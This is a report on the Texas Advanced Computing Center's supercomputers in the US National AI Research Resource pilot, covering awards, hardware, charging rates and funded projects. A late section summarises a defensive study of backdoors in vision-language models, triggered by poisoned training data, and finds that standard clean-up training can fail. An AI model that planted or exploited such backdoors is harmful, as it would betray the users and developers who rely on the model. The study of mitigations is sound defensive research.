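# The Texas Advanced Computing Center in the National AI Research Resource Pilot

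## What the pilot was and how it awarded computing time

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot is a United States government program that gives researchers and teachers free use of computers, AI models and data. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds scientific research and education, leads the program and launched it with partner agencies on January 24, 2024. The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), the supercomputing center of the University of Texas at Austin, supplied three of the computers, Frontera and Lonestar6 at the launch and Vista later.

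AI research relies largely on chips called graphics processing units (GPUs) to train and run models, and technology companies buy them on a scale that universities cannot match. Dan Stanzione, TACC's executive director, said in UT Austin News' *The State of the Supercomputers* that corporate demand was drawing away his staff and making it harder to get chips that used to go almost entirely to centers like his. The pilot pools resources that public and private owners are willing to share. At the launch, NSF presented it as a "proof of concept" that would inform the design of a full national resource and, the agency hoped, attract the money to build one.

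### Origins, partners and parts

Congress took the first step in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which told NSF and the White House science office to form a task force on whether such a resource was feasible and how to build it. According to NSF, the task force started work in June 2021 and dissolved in April 2023, 90 days after submitting its final report. Its twelve expert members included Stanzione and Michael Norman, a former director of the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Since September 2026, that center has led the NAIRR Operations Center, which will run the resource after the pilot, with TACC as its partner. Both centers now in charge of the resource thus helped design it. In a letter at the front of the NAIRR Task Force (2023) report, the heads of NSF and the White House science office called the resource a foundational investment that would help to "advance trustworthy AI".

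On October 30, 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which laid out a policy for safe, secure and trustworthy AI and gave NSF 90 days to start a pilot. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* lists the order in its notes to the 2020 act. Agencies, universities and companies met at NSF in early November to begin designing the pilot, according to Dillon's *NAIRR Pilot Takes Flight with First Call for AI-Related Research Proposals* (2024). It launched 86 days after the order.

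By mid-2026 NSF counted 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies, nonprofits and foundations as partners. The Department of Energy offered time on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. NASA offered datasets, and the standards agency NIST offered advice on managing AI risks. The chipmaker Nvidia pledged $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing on its own cloud service, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI promised up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. Anthropic offered access to its Claude model to ten researchers working on climate change.

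The organizers divided the pilot into four parts, which TACC described in its announcement. NAIRR Open gave researchers access to computers and other resources through a shared web portal. NAIRR Secure, under the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health, dealt with research that needs privacy and security protections, such as work on medical records. AFCEA, an association for defense and technology professionals, reported from the launch briefing that NAIRR Software was meant to help AI tools and platforms from different providers work together, and that NAIRR Classroom was meant to reach new communities through teaching, training and user support. NSF has since renamed NAIRR Open to "NAIRR for Research" and NAIRR Software to "NAIRR Data and Models".

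### The center in Austin

The University of Texas had run mainframe computers since the late 1960s, but funding for them shrank in the 1990s. TACC opened in 2001 as a fresh start, with what Stanzione remembers as "about 12 staffers and a hand-me-down supercomputer". By 2024 it had about 200 staff, almost half of them doctoral-level research scientists, and its machines were used by scientists at some 450 institutions worldwide, including about 350 American universities.

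TACC has that reach because, although it belongs to a state university, most of its money comes from NSF, which supports open science anywhere in the country. Stanzione told UT Austin News that he was not sure everyone on his campus knew the center was there. TACC's computers helped analyze the data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 and the detection of gravitational waves in 2015. They run hurricane forecasts when a storm is in the Gulf, and during the COVID-19 pandemic researchers used them, with AI, to scan billions of molecules for possible drugs. For most of TACC's history, NSF paid for one machine at a time, each with a useful life of four or five years. In July 2024, the agency announced that TACC would become a Leadership-Class Computing Facility, with plans that span about a decade.

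TACC was therefore used to serving researchers from other universities when the pilot began. NSF already ran a program, ACCESS, that allocated time on academic supercomputers, and several of the pilot's first computers came from centers in that program. Scientists could use both programs. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a guide for its own researchers, suggests choosing a part of a project that fits the pilot's themes and could succeed within 12 months, and running it alongside work on an ACCESS award.

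### What a project received

TACC is one of the pilot's resource providers, organizations that make computers, models, data or software available to projects the pilot has approved. Successful applicants received an allocation, which was a fixed amount of computing time or service on a named resource. Allocations did not include money, and the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* told applicants that they should already have funds for the research itself. According to NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* brochure, anyone could take open datasets and open models from the portal without applying, but computing time and access to certain commercial models required a request.

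Providers measure computing time in different ways. A supercomputer is a cluster of servers called nodes, and a node-hour is the use of one node for one hour. Since one node may hold several GPUs, some providers count GPU-hours instead. Many convert either figure into their own service units to charge projects, at a rate that depends on the machine and the type of node.

Maytal Dahan, who directs work on portals and other interfaces at TACC, showed how much these units can differ in a talk to prospective applicants on January 22, 2026. The slides, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), work through an invented course with 150 students. Each student uses an ordinary online notebook for 6 hours a week over 18 weeks, for a total of 16,200 hours. Vocareum, the company providing the notebooks, charges by the student, so the request is for 150 units. For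 a final project, each student also needs a large GPU for 10 hours a week over two weeks, for a total of 3,000 hours. Jetstream2, a cloud system at Indiana University, charges 32 service units for each GPU hour, so that request is for 96,000 units. The sum of a project's service units across machines therefore does not measure how much computing it did, and a fair comparison requires the hours and the type of chip.

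### The first call, January to March 1, 2024

NSF and the Department of Energy issued the first call for requests as soon as the pilot launched and kept it open until March 1, 2024. Applicants wrote a description of at most three pages, following an outline in the NAIRR Pilot instructions. The outline started with the scientific goal, a timetable and a plan for publishing. Applicants then estimated the computing and storage the work would need and named a preferred machine, with a second choice in case the first was full. Last, they described the help they would want from the provider's staff, any legal restrictions on their code or data, the team's experience and how soon it could start.

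The theme was "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", the same three adjectives as in Biden's order. The organizers gave five examples of the research aims they had in mind:

- testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI systems;
- making models more accurate, valid and reliable while controlling bias;
- making trained models easier to interpret and better at protecting privacy;
- making models less vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which someone crafts inputs to make a model fail;
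- finding better ways to assure that a model's behavior "aligns with societal values and obeys safety guarantees".

Projects on health care, the environment, infrastructure or AI education could also apply, but they came second.

Reviewers judged each request on six criteria: its fit with the theme, the project's readiness and prospects for near-term progress, the feasibility of its technical approach, its need for advanced computing, the team's experience with such computing and with managing data, and the estimated requirements. The last five concern whether a team needed a large machine and could use it quickly, rather than the subject of its research. That emphasis makes sense for a program that was lending out time and had to show results within a trial period.

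Projects had to fit within six months, and the organizers referred anyone with a longer plan to other programs. Teams had to submit short updates after one month and three months, and a three-page report at the end. All results had to be open and publishable, so researchers who expected to produce commercial intellectual property had to approach a computing center separately. The pilot posted the title and abstract of every project it supported, along with the lead researcher's name and affiliation. These postings make it possible to trace what ran on TACC's machines.

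Reviewers considered requests and issued decisions every two weeks, and they planned to continue until the computing time set aside for the call ran out. The first call led to the pilot's first 35 awards. In an award supporting the pilot's allocation work, NSF describes drawing on policies, procedures and tools from the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which brought public and private supercomputers together in 2020 for research on the pandemic.

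### The process by January 2026

A broader call followed in spring 2024. It doubled project length to 12 months and added resources from companies and nonprofits to the federal ones, according to the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024), written for its researchers that May. The organizers set no upper limit on requests. If a good project asked for more time than its chosen machine had available, they would move it to other machines with room.

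By January 2026, when Dahan spoke, the pilot's reviewers were meeting about once a month, with the 15th as a soft deadline. Researchers could submit a request, still about three pages long, at any time. At least two reviewers read each one, and more did if it was large or complicated. Dahan and colleagues warned applicants not to treat the request as a grant proposal. Reviewers wanted to see how applicants had calculated the time they needed, including how many runs they planned, on what hardware, for how long, and what earlier tests those figures were based on.

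Proposals that passed went on to matching, in which a committee with a representative from every resource provider assigned them to particular resources. The committee could change the amount of time or the machine based on reviewers' suggestions or availability. Applicants who wanted only government-funded resources could ask to keep their proposals hidden from the companies. Applicants learned of an award within three months of the request. Setting up access took another one to three weeks, and the team then had 12 months to use its time. This was slower than the two-week cycle of 2024, but applicants no longer had to apply while a call was open.

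Availability mattered a good deal by then because some of the corporate offers had stopped. Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as on pause. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, a national laboratory center that also contributed machines, had told applicants in its *NAIRR Program* that resources might leave the pilot once projects had claimed what the resources' owners had promised. TACC's three machines were all still listed, along with federally supported systems in Illinois, Indiana, Pittsburgh and San Diego.

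Besides the main research track there were now three others. A start-up project gave a team up to three months on one resource to test its software and measure its needs. Teams applied through an online form, and reviewers answered within two weeks. This let newcomers without access to a large computer make the test runs they needed for a full request. The classroom track served courses and short training programs. In the partnership track, companies worked closely with selected projects on topics and deadlines of their own. Microsoft, for example, offered up to $3.5 million in cloud credits for AI work on scientific problems such as drug discovery, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*.

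Reviewers acting for the whole pilot judged the proposals; in the first call, they were staff from several participating sites. The matching committee, on which TACC and every other provider had a seat, decided which machine each project would use and for how much time. TACC made its own decisions about its machines. Eligibility rules and security arrangements varied by resource, and each provider worked directly with new users to get them started. Some TACC staff had wider influence, including Dahan, who worked with the pilot's coordination office and on its portal. Even so, the projects placed on Frontera, Lonestar6 and Vista reflect the pilot's priorities and the available capacity more than TACC's research preferences.

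### From trustworthy AI to AI for science

The review criteria hardly changed between 2024 and 2026, but the focus areas behind the first criterion did. Dahan and colleagues listed six for research requests. The first combined AI methods for scientific discovery with work to "improve AI interpretability, security and trust". The other five were faster science through automation and new design methods, the use of sensitive data from several sources, the integration of simulations with AI, open-source AI tools and datasets, and workforce training. The list no longer named bias, adversarial attacks, societal values or safety guarantees. Safety researchers could still apply, and one sample project in the talk was benchmarking existing models for "capabilities, security, and trust". But such projects now fell under half of one item in a list mostly about using AI to do other science, whereas two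 years earlier they would have had priority.

The shift in the pilot's priorities came before the change of administration in January 2025. The University of Rhode Island's notice of May 14, 2024, when the pilot was less than four months old, already listed AI methods for scientific discovery first, followed by open-source models for specific applications and the use of large models to explore complex datasets. Dillon had reported in January 2024 that the organizers expected to follow the first call with an open one in the spring, so the priority for trustworthy AI seems to have been the theme of the first round rather than a settled policy that someone later reversed.

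The 2024 list included areas for particular fields, such as earth, environmental and climate challenges, but by January 2026 these were no longer on the list. In its mid-2026 description of the resource, NSF again listed interpretability, security and trust separately, as one of four overall goals. The other three were faster discovery, a larger AI workforce and greater capacity.

### The change of wording in 2026

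On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NSF is updating its communications to use the new term, according to its *Super Intelligence* page. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the legal definition stays the same and existing grants are exempt.

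The order may change what NAIRR stands for. *Building the Future of AI Accessibility* (Hoke, 2026), a UC San Diego article of November 12, expands it as "National Architecture for Innovation, Research, and Resource-sharing", which no longer mentions AI. UC San Diego leads the new Operations Center, so the phrase may well have come from NSF. However, NSF used the old name, National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, when it announced the center in September. In early October, a week after the order, the menu on the agency's super intelligence page still listed the "National AI Research Resource Pilot".

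## The three machines: Frontera, Lonestar6 and Vista

TACC and its funders planned all three machines mainly for purposes other than the NAIRR pilot. Most nodes in Frontera and Lonestar6, which opened in 2019 and 2021, have ordinary processors (CPUs) and no GPU. Vista, which opened in 2024, has a GPU in most of its nodes. The size of the models a project could train therefore depended heavily on which machine it used.

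### Frontera

NSF awarded TACC $60 million in 2018 to build Frontera, according to TACC's *Frontera*. The first users got access in June 2019, and the machine entered full production that September. NSF wanted it for scientific problems too large for other academic computers. NSF's allocation program was to distribute up to 80% of the machine's hours, more than 55 million node-hours a year.

The main part of Frontera had 8,368 nodes with Intel CPUs. TACC designed it for double-precision arithmetic, which uses 64 bits for each number. Many simulations need that precision because small rounding errors can build up over a long calculation. AI training works with much less precise numbers, often 16 bits each, and gains more from GPUs that can process many of them at once.

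Only about 1% of Frontera's nodes had GPUs, so most of the machine was of little use for training large neural networks. The 90 GPU nodes were in a separate section, cooled by submerging the servers in liquid. Each had four Nvidia Quadro RTX 5000s, for a total of 360 GPUs. The RTX 5000 is a graphics workstation card with 16 GB of memory.

Frontera was already near the end of its life when the pilot began. In 2025 TACC announced in *Allocations* that it would take no more applications for large awards through Frontera's own program. The machine was over six years old and federal funding for the coming year was uncertain, so TACC could not promise that either Frontera or its successor, Horizon, would be available for a full year. It expected to shut Frontera down around May 31, 2026. Dahan and colleagues still listed the machine for pilot applicants in January 2026, although a new 12-month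 project would have run well past the planned shutdown.

Frontera lasted a little longer. In TACC's *The Future of Frontera and Horizon*, Stanzione told users in spring 2026 that the center would keep it running on a "best effort" basis until September 30, but warned that replacements for some parts no longer existed. TACC later moved the date again, and the last day to submit jobs was October 15, 2026, according to its *User Updates*. By then Frontera had run more than 8 million jobs. Users had four months to retrieve their files.

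### Lonestar6

Texas universities funded Lonestar6. In December 2020 the University of Texas regents approved $8.4 million for a program that gives researchers at the system's 13 institutions free computing and data storage. UT Austin News' *Lonestar6 Supercomputer Expands Texas Leadership in Critical Technology* reported that another $2 million came from Texas A&M, Texas Tech, the University of North Texas system and two research centers at UT Austin. The $10.4 million total also paid for a storage system. *UT releases new supercomputer for researchers* (Mahapatra, 2021) reported that TACC let its staff and some expert users test the machine first and planned to accept new jobs from December 2021.

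Lonestar6 started with very few GPUs. In March 2022, TACC (2022) described 16 nodes with two Nvidia A100s each and said that any change would most likely mean fewer GPUs in each node. By June 2026, however, TACC's *Lonestar6 User Guide* listed 84 nodes with three A100s each, 252 in total, alongside 560 nodes with CPUs only. Four more nodes had two of Nvidia's newer H100s each. The A100s have 40 GB of memory, two and a half times as much as Frontera's GPUs.

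The guide still says that Lonestar6 is for researchers at the University of Texas System and its partner universities. However, TACC also offered the A100 nodes to researchers across the country through NSF's Frontera project, where they replaced Longhorn, a GPU system TACC had retired. This may be why the pilot's organizers list Lonestar6 among the "federally supported" resources even though Texas institutions paid for it. Lonestar6 was still in service in late 2026.

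### Vista

NSF paid for Vista by adding money to its Frontera award. In the September 4, 2024 announcement that Vista was in full production, Stanzione called it a bridge between Frontera and Horizon. Vista's CPUs use the Arm design, while Frontera's and Lonestar6's use the x86 design found in most servers. Researchers have to rebuild some of their software for Arm, and Vista let them do so before Horizon arrived.

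According to TACC's *Vista User Guide*, Vista has 600 nodes built around Nvidia's Grace Hopper chip, which combines a CPU with a GPU, and 256 nodes with CPUs only. Each Grace Hopper node has one GPU with 96 GB of memory and a CPU with 116 GB. The chip links the two directly, over a faster connection than most servers use, and lets each use the other's memory, which helps when a model is slightly too big for the GPU.

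TACC's user guide calls this GPU an H200, while its page on Vista's hardware and the pilot's slides call it an H100. The hardware page gives a peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, about three times the 312 trillion of an A100. The user guide's figure is twice as high, but the hardware page gives that number for 8-bit arithmetic, so the lower one is safer for comparison. Adam Klivans, a computer scientist at UT Austin who trained large models on Vista during its test period, said in the announcement that its speeds were "well beyond" those of TACC's other advanced systems.

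Vista was not among the machines TACC named when it joined the pilot in early 2024. The September announcement, TACC's *Vista* (2024), said that time on it "will be available" through the pilot but gave no date. Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025), a talk from late September 2025, listed Vista among the resources, so it became available to pilot projects at some point in the year between. It remains in service, and TACC took it down for a day of maintenance on December 1, 2026.

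### TACC's share of the pilot's GPUs

In January 2026 Dahan and colleagues gave GPU counts for the pilot's main federally supported machines. They put five systems in the most powerful group, which has H100s or Grace Hopper chips:

| System | Site | GPUs listed |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | TACC | 608 |
| DeltaAI | National Center for Supercomputing Applications, Illinois | 456 |
| Expanse AI | San Diego Supercomputer Center | 136 |
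| Bridges-2 | Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | 80 |
| Anvil AI | Purdue University | 80 |

Vista's 608 GPUs are about 45% of the 1,360 in this group, and evidently make up the whole machine. TACC's user guide lists 600 Grace Hopper nodes, but it also says that they fill 19 racks of 32, which makes 608. The counts for the other sites also cover whole machines, or close to it. For example, ACCESS describes DeltaAI as 114 nodes with four GPUs each, which comes to exactly 456.

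Lonestar6 is the exception, because Dahan and colleagues listed 48 A100s, less than a fifth of the 252 in the user guide. Sixteen of today's three-GPU nodes would have 48 GPUs, so TACC might have set aside 16 nodes for the pilot. But the machine also had 16 GPU nodes early on, so the organizers could have used an outdated count from when each had three GPUs. TACC has not published an explanation, but an old count seems somewhat more likely because the other entries are whole machines.

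Vista's 45% is its share of the listed hardware, and pilot projects may have received a much larger or smaller share of their computing time from it. They shared the machine with researchers who got time through NSF's Frontera project and with local groups, for whom UT Austin ran a separate call for proposals. NSF bought some GPUs specifically for the pilot, but at other centers. According to ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research*, the additions in Illinois included 208 Grace Hopper chips for pilot projects. If DeltaAI's 456 chips do not include these, Vista's share of the hardware drops to about 39%. The 45% figure also excludes a few H100s and similar GPUs in mixed systems, and everything companies offered.

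### What fits on each machine

GPU memory often determines whether a project can run at all. Full fine-tuning, for example, means continuing to train all of a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, on a team's own data. A common method needs about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient (which shows how to adjust it) and 12 for a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages that guide the adjustments. An open language model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 128 GB, plus memory for activations, the intermediate results the model produces as it processes each batch of data.

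No single GPU on Frontera, Lonestar6 or Vista has that much memory, so the team would have to split the work. The table shows the minimum for this example.

| | Frontera | Lonestar6 (A100 nodes) | Vista |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per GPU | 16 GB | 40 GB | 96 GB |
| GPUs per node | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPU memory per node | 64 GB | 120 GB | 96 GB |
| Fewest GPUs for 128 GB | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Fewest nodes | 2 | 2 | 2 |

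The team would need at least two nodes on any of the machines to keep everything in GPU memory, but the room left for activations differs. The eight GPUs in two Frontera nodes hold exactly 128 GB, which leaves no room, so in practice the team would need a third node. Two full nodes would leave 112 GB free on Lonestar6 and 64 GB on Vista. On Vista, the team could also manage with one node by keeping the 96 GB of copies and averages in the CPU's memory and only the 32 GB of parameters and gradients on the GPU. Training would be slower because data would have to move between the two.

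Other pilot machines were better suited to this job. One DeltaAI node has four GPUs with 96 GB each and could hold the whole example with plenty to spare. Vista has only one GPU per node, so any model too large for 96 GB has to use either the CPU's memory or the network between nodes.

Running a trained model takes far less memory than training it. At 2 bytes per parameter, the same model needs 16 GB, which fits easily on one A100 or one of Vista's GPUs. It would fill an RTX 5000, so a team using Frontera just to test the model's answers would have had to use two GPUs or compress the model.

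Limits on job size also restrict the size of model a team can fine-tune. A single job on Vista can use up to 64 Grace Hopper nodes, with 6,144 GB of GPU memory in total. On Lonestar6 the limit for A100 jobs was eight nodes, or 960 GB, according to *TACC Longstar6 Instruction* (2025), a user's guide that reproduces the center's table of job queues. By the same 16-byte rule, and again not counting activations, a team could fully fine-tune a model of up to 384 billion parameters on Vista but only 60 billion on Lonestar6.

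Jobs on both machines can run for at most 48 hours. A team with a longer training run has to save its progress, submit a new job and wait for its turn again. In the talk *An Update on the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility*, Stanzione (2026) said that users complained most often about waiting time and that the 48-hour limit was also among their top five complaints.

### How TACC charges for time

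TACC charges by the node-hour, at a rate that depends on the type of node. An hour on an ordinary CPU node of Frontera or Lonestar6 uses one service unit. In its policy for the Frontera project, TACC set the hourly rate at 3 units for a Frontera node with four RTX 5000 GPUs and 4 units for a Lonestar6 node with three A100s. The 4-unit rate roughly reflects how much more a GPU node costs than a CPU node.

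TACC charges for the whole node even if some of its GPUs sit idle, because nobody else can use them during the job. A two-hour job on one A100 node therefore uses 8 units whether it runs on one GPU or all three. A job that runs on a single GPU uses three times as many units per working GPU as one that runs on all three. Lonestar6 has a queue for small jobs with a lower rate of 1.5 units an hour, which reduces this penalty.

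On Vista, the standard node is the Grace Hopper node, which uses 1 unit an hour. A CPU-only node uses a third of a unit. The fine-tuning example, on two nodes, would therefore use 6 units an hour on Frontera, 8 on Lonestar6 and 2 on Vista. A unit on Vista stands for an hour on a much more powerful node, so these figures don't mean that Vista is four times cheaper to provide than Lonestar6.

TACC probably charged pilot projects at the same rates as everyone else. It sets rates by queue, and the table in *TACC Longstar6 Instruction* lists 4 units for the A100 queue, as the Frontera policy does, with no separate rate for any group of users. But neither the policy nor the user guides mention pilot awards. TACC also adjusts its rates to supply and demand. In late 2026, for example, it raised the rate for H100 nodes on Stampede3, another TACC machine, from 6 to 8 units an hour.

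An A100 node on Lonestar6 uses 4 service units an hour, so an award of 1,000 service units provides 250 node-hours, or 750 GPU-hours if the team uses all three GPUs. An award of 1,000 node-hours on the same nodes would provide 3,000 GPU-hours.

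## The projects that ran on TACC's machines

On May 6, 2024, NSF and the Department of Energy announced the first 35 projects to receive computing time through the pilot. According to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024), 27 of them would run on machines funded by NSF. These machines included Delta at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, Frontera and Lonestar6 at TACC, and Neocortex in Pittsburgh. The other eight projects would run on systems the department supports. Three of those eight would use a collection of unusual AI chips near Chicago, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects*.

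Some of the 35 projects directly addressed the call's theme, including work on the safety and security of language models, deepfake detection, and synthetic data that protects the privacy of people in the original records. Others applied AI to farming, medicine or the environment.

### TACC's part of the first round

The Department of Energy did not break the 27 awards down by machine. NCSA reported that a majority of them, or at least 14, received time on Delta. At most 13 projects used only other machines, and at least one of these used Neocortex. If each project used a single machine, TACC had between 2 and 12 of the first 35 awards, with at least one each on Frontera and Lonestar6.

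Antypas (2025) noted in *Overview of NSF’s Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* that some pilot projects had access to several resources. A project on Delta could therefore have used a TACC machine as well.

Delta's hardware can explain its popularity. Dahan and colleagues listed it with 400 A100 GPUs and 400 A40s, each with at least 40 GB of memory. Frontera's GPUs had much less memory, Lonestar6 had far fewer A100s, and Vista was not yet in full production. A team that wanted to train or test a language model had good reason to put Delta first on its request.

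It is harder to find out which projects went to TACC, because the public postings promised in the *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* did not have to include the machine or the amount of time awarded. By January 2026, Dahan and colleagues were telling applicants that the pilot's website also had information on the resources awarded. That website is the place to make a full count by machine and subject, because NSF and the universities have publicized only some of the awards.

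UConn Today's *AI Research on Arctic Permafrost Thaw Receives Support from NAIRR Pilot Program* (2024) described a first-round project led by Chandi Witharana, who uses AI and satellite images to map permafrost damage, buildings and roads across the Arctic. The images show details less than a meter across. The article did not specify which computer the project would use. It could equally have been one of TACC's machines or Delta.

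University announcements, an NSF article and a research paper describe three projects that ran on TACC machines. One used Lonestar6, one used Frontera, and one used a TACC machine that the university did not name. Because this sample is small and includes only publicized projects, it shows the kinds of work TACC supported better than it shows how common each kind was.

### Antibody models on Lonestar6

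The best-known researcher to use TACC through the pilot is David Baker of the University of Washington, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for designing proteins by computer. Bates's article for NSF, *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, reports that Baker's group received 5,000 hours on Lonestar6 to train AI models of how biological molecules interact, including how antibodies interact with other proteins.

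Antibodies are proteins that the immune system makes to bind to particular targets, such as part of a virus. Many drugs are antibodies. A model that could reliably predict how an antibody and its target fit together would help researchers design new antibodies with fewer laboratory experiments. This prediction is difficult because the binding parts vary greatly between antibodies. Models of other proteins can often learn from similar sequences in related species, but such sequences are less useful for antibodies.

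Bates did not specify what kind of hours the group received, and the possible units differ considerably in size. The table shows what 5,000 would mean in each unit at TACC's rate for A100 nodes, if the group used all three GPUs in every node.

| Meaning of "5,000 hours" | Node-hours | GPU-hours | Service units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node-hours | 5,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| GPU-hours | 1,667 | 5,000 | 6,667 |
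| Service units | 1,250 | 3,750 | 5,000 |

The 5,000 hours seem least likely to be GPU-hours, because TACC charges for whole nodes. Node-hours are the most natural reading. But TACC charges one service unit for an hour on an ordinary Lonestar6 CPU node, so someone could easily have described 5,000 service units as 5,000 hours. The award was therefore probably worth either 15,000 or 3,750 GPU-hours. Running nonstop on eight A100 nodes, the most a single job can use, the group would have used up the larger amount in 26 days and the smaller in six and a half.

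Either amount is small compared with some awards on Delta. NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, announced an award of 50,000 GPU-hours there for a project on AI vision models, more than three times the highest estimate for Baker's group. The comparison is approximate because half of Delta's GPUs are A40s, which are slower than A100s for most AI training.

Bates said the training was still in progress and reported no results. Baker's laboratory publishes many papers on protein design and has other sources of computing, so a new antibody model from the group can be attributed to this award only if the paper's acknowledgments credit the pilot or Lonestar6.

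### Predicting which viruses could infect people

The second project came from Debswapna Bhattacharya, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech. The pilot announced it in another group of awards in late May 2024. Virginia Tech (2024) reported that Bhattacharya would use TACC's GPUs for "foundational AI models for pandemic prediction". Foundation models are large models that learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.

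Most new viral diseases in humans come from animals. Bhattacharya's team wanted to model how viruses evolve to predict which newly found viral sequences might be able to infect people and which genetic changes could help known strains do so. Laboratory experiments can address both questions, but Bhattacharya said they are expensive, slow and potentially dangerous. Researchers could use a model to examine many more sequences and help decide which ones to study further. The team hoped its predictions would eventually also help with developing drugs and vaccines.

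Bhattacharya planned to work with six other computer scientists at Virginia Tech. One of them, Anuj Karpatne, had a first-round award of his own for a model of water quality in lakes, but that work ran on Summit at Oak Ridge.

Virginia Tech did not name the TACC machine or give the number of hours. The machine was almost certainly Frontera or Lonestar6, the two TACC had offered to the pilot by then. The choice would have affected the work, since a model that fits on one of Lonestar6's A100s might have to be split across several of Frontera's smaller GPUs.

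The project had six months to use its computing time, as in the first call. The broader call that followed gave projects 12 months. The reviewers therefore seem to have approved the project under the first call's theme, "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", probably as one of the health care projects that call also allowed.

### Teaching AI to tie knots, on Frontera

The 2025 paper *Knot So Simple* presents a simulated environment for testing spatial reasoning, in which an AI system looks at images of a rope and has to manipulate it into a particular knot. The number of times the rope crosses itself is a simple measure of difficulty, so researchers can train a system on knots with few crossings and then test it on more complicated ones.

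This kind of test is useful because a system can do well on familiar examples without learning a skill that carries over to new ones. Robots that handle cables, clothing or surgical thread would need that skill, since soft objects can take an enormous number of shapes.

In the acknowledgments, the researchers thank the pilot, then Frontera and Delta. They also thank Empire AI, a computing consortium in New York State, and mention an academic grant from Nvidia. They do not say which experiments ran on which machine. The order suggests that the time on Frontera and Delta came through the pilot, but researchers could also get time on Frontera directly from TACC or NSF. TACC can therefore take credit for supporting the paper, but not for any particular result.

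### Vista and the classroom

Vista was not yet open when the first groups of projects began. None of the announcements or papers above mentions it, though it later became TACC's most powerful offering to the pilot. The named projects therefore ran on TACC's older, less powerful machines and provide little evidence of what researchers did with Vista.

The classroom projects Bates chose as examples all ran outside TACC. Students at the University of Southern Mississippi worked on cybersecurity problems in Vocareum's online notebooks. Southern Oregon University, which has few computers of its own, used Jetstream2 in Indiana to introduce undergraduates to machine learning. At the University of California, Berkeley, graduate students in environmental science used a system hosted in San Diego to build software that compares large commercial models with smaller open ones.

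These choices make sense for teaching because a student in a weekly class needs a notebook that opens right away, and jobs on TACC's machines wait in a queue. A short training course on supercomputing could still have made good use of Lonestar6 or Vista, and TACC may have hosted one that isn't among the examples.

### Safety projects on other machines

None of the three projects linked to TACC set out to make AI systems safer. The pilot did support such work, and several universities named the machines involved:

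| Subject | University | Machine | Time announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable models for collaboration between people and AI | Maryland | Delta | 20,000 GPU-hours |
| Accuracy and robustness of compressed language models | Utah | Delta | 20,000 hours |
| Trustworthy question answering | Virginia Tech | Neocortex | none given |
| Defenses against attacks and hallucinations | Florida Atlantic | Anvil AI | 10,000 GPU-hours |

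Furong Huang, who leads the Maryland project, said in TRAILS's *Furong Huang Part of New Federal Initiative to Advance AI* that the award would let the team move from small prototypes to "robust, trustworthy AI foundation models". According to the University of Utah, Vivek Srikumar's team would use its computing time to test techniques for compressing language models. Compression makes a model cheaper to run and small enough for devices such as phones, but it can also damage what the model learned in training. Bates places the Utah project on DeltaAI rather than Delta, but NCSA runs both machines.

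At Virginia Tech, Xuan Wang set out to reduce false answers from open language models by using guidance from GPT-4, a stronger model, to improve their reasoning. The more recent Florida Atlantic project deals with models that process both images and text, according to Nussbaum (2026) in *Dr. Ahmed Imteaj Awarded NSF NAIRR Pilot Grant to Advance Safer AI*. Purdue University's Anvil AI provided 5,000 service units, which Nussbaum equated to 10,000 GPU-hours. The same number of units on Lonestar6's A100 nodes would provide at most 3,750 GPU-hours, on an older chip.

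NSF also pays for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service for interpretability research that runs on DeltaAI. Antypas said its purpose is to let scientists "probe and alter internals of trillion-parameter AI models". Companies usually let outsiders see only a model's answers, so researchers need this kind of access to study how a very large model produces them.

It is harder to tell where the safety project with the clearest published result ran. In April 2025 Antypas presented this project, a study of backdoors led by Jeff Bilmes at the University of Washington, as one of four highlights of the pilot. An attacker creates a backdoor by slipping altered examples into a model's training data. The model then behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, which makes it produce the answer the attacker wants.

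*Effective Backdoor Mitigation Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, a 2023 workshop paper, examined models such as CLIP, which learn to match images with captions. Other researchers had proposed removing backdoors from these models by training them further on clean image-caption pairs with a combination of two objectives. The paper reported that this method is not effective when the model was originally trained with a better objective than the standard one. Someone who downloads a model therefore cannot assume that a standard cleaning method has made it safe.

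*Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-Training Objective* (Verma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) is the full journal version of an earlier workshop paper. The workshop paper reported the main finding before the pilot launched in January 2024, so pilot time can only have helped with later experiments. Antypas did not name the machine Bilmes used. Baker, who works at the same university, used Lonestar6, but that is no reason to think Bilmes did.

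### How much of TACC's share was safety research

Whether the three projects linked to TACC count as safety research depends heavily on the definition. None meets a narrow one, which requires a project to study how AI systems fail, how people could attack them, or how to understand and control them. Baker and Bhattacharya used AI to study biology. Better pandemic prediction could make people safer, but from viruses rather than from AI.

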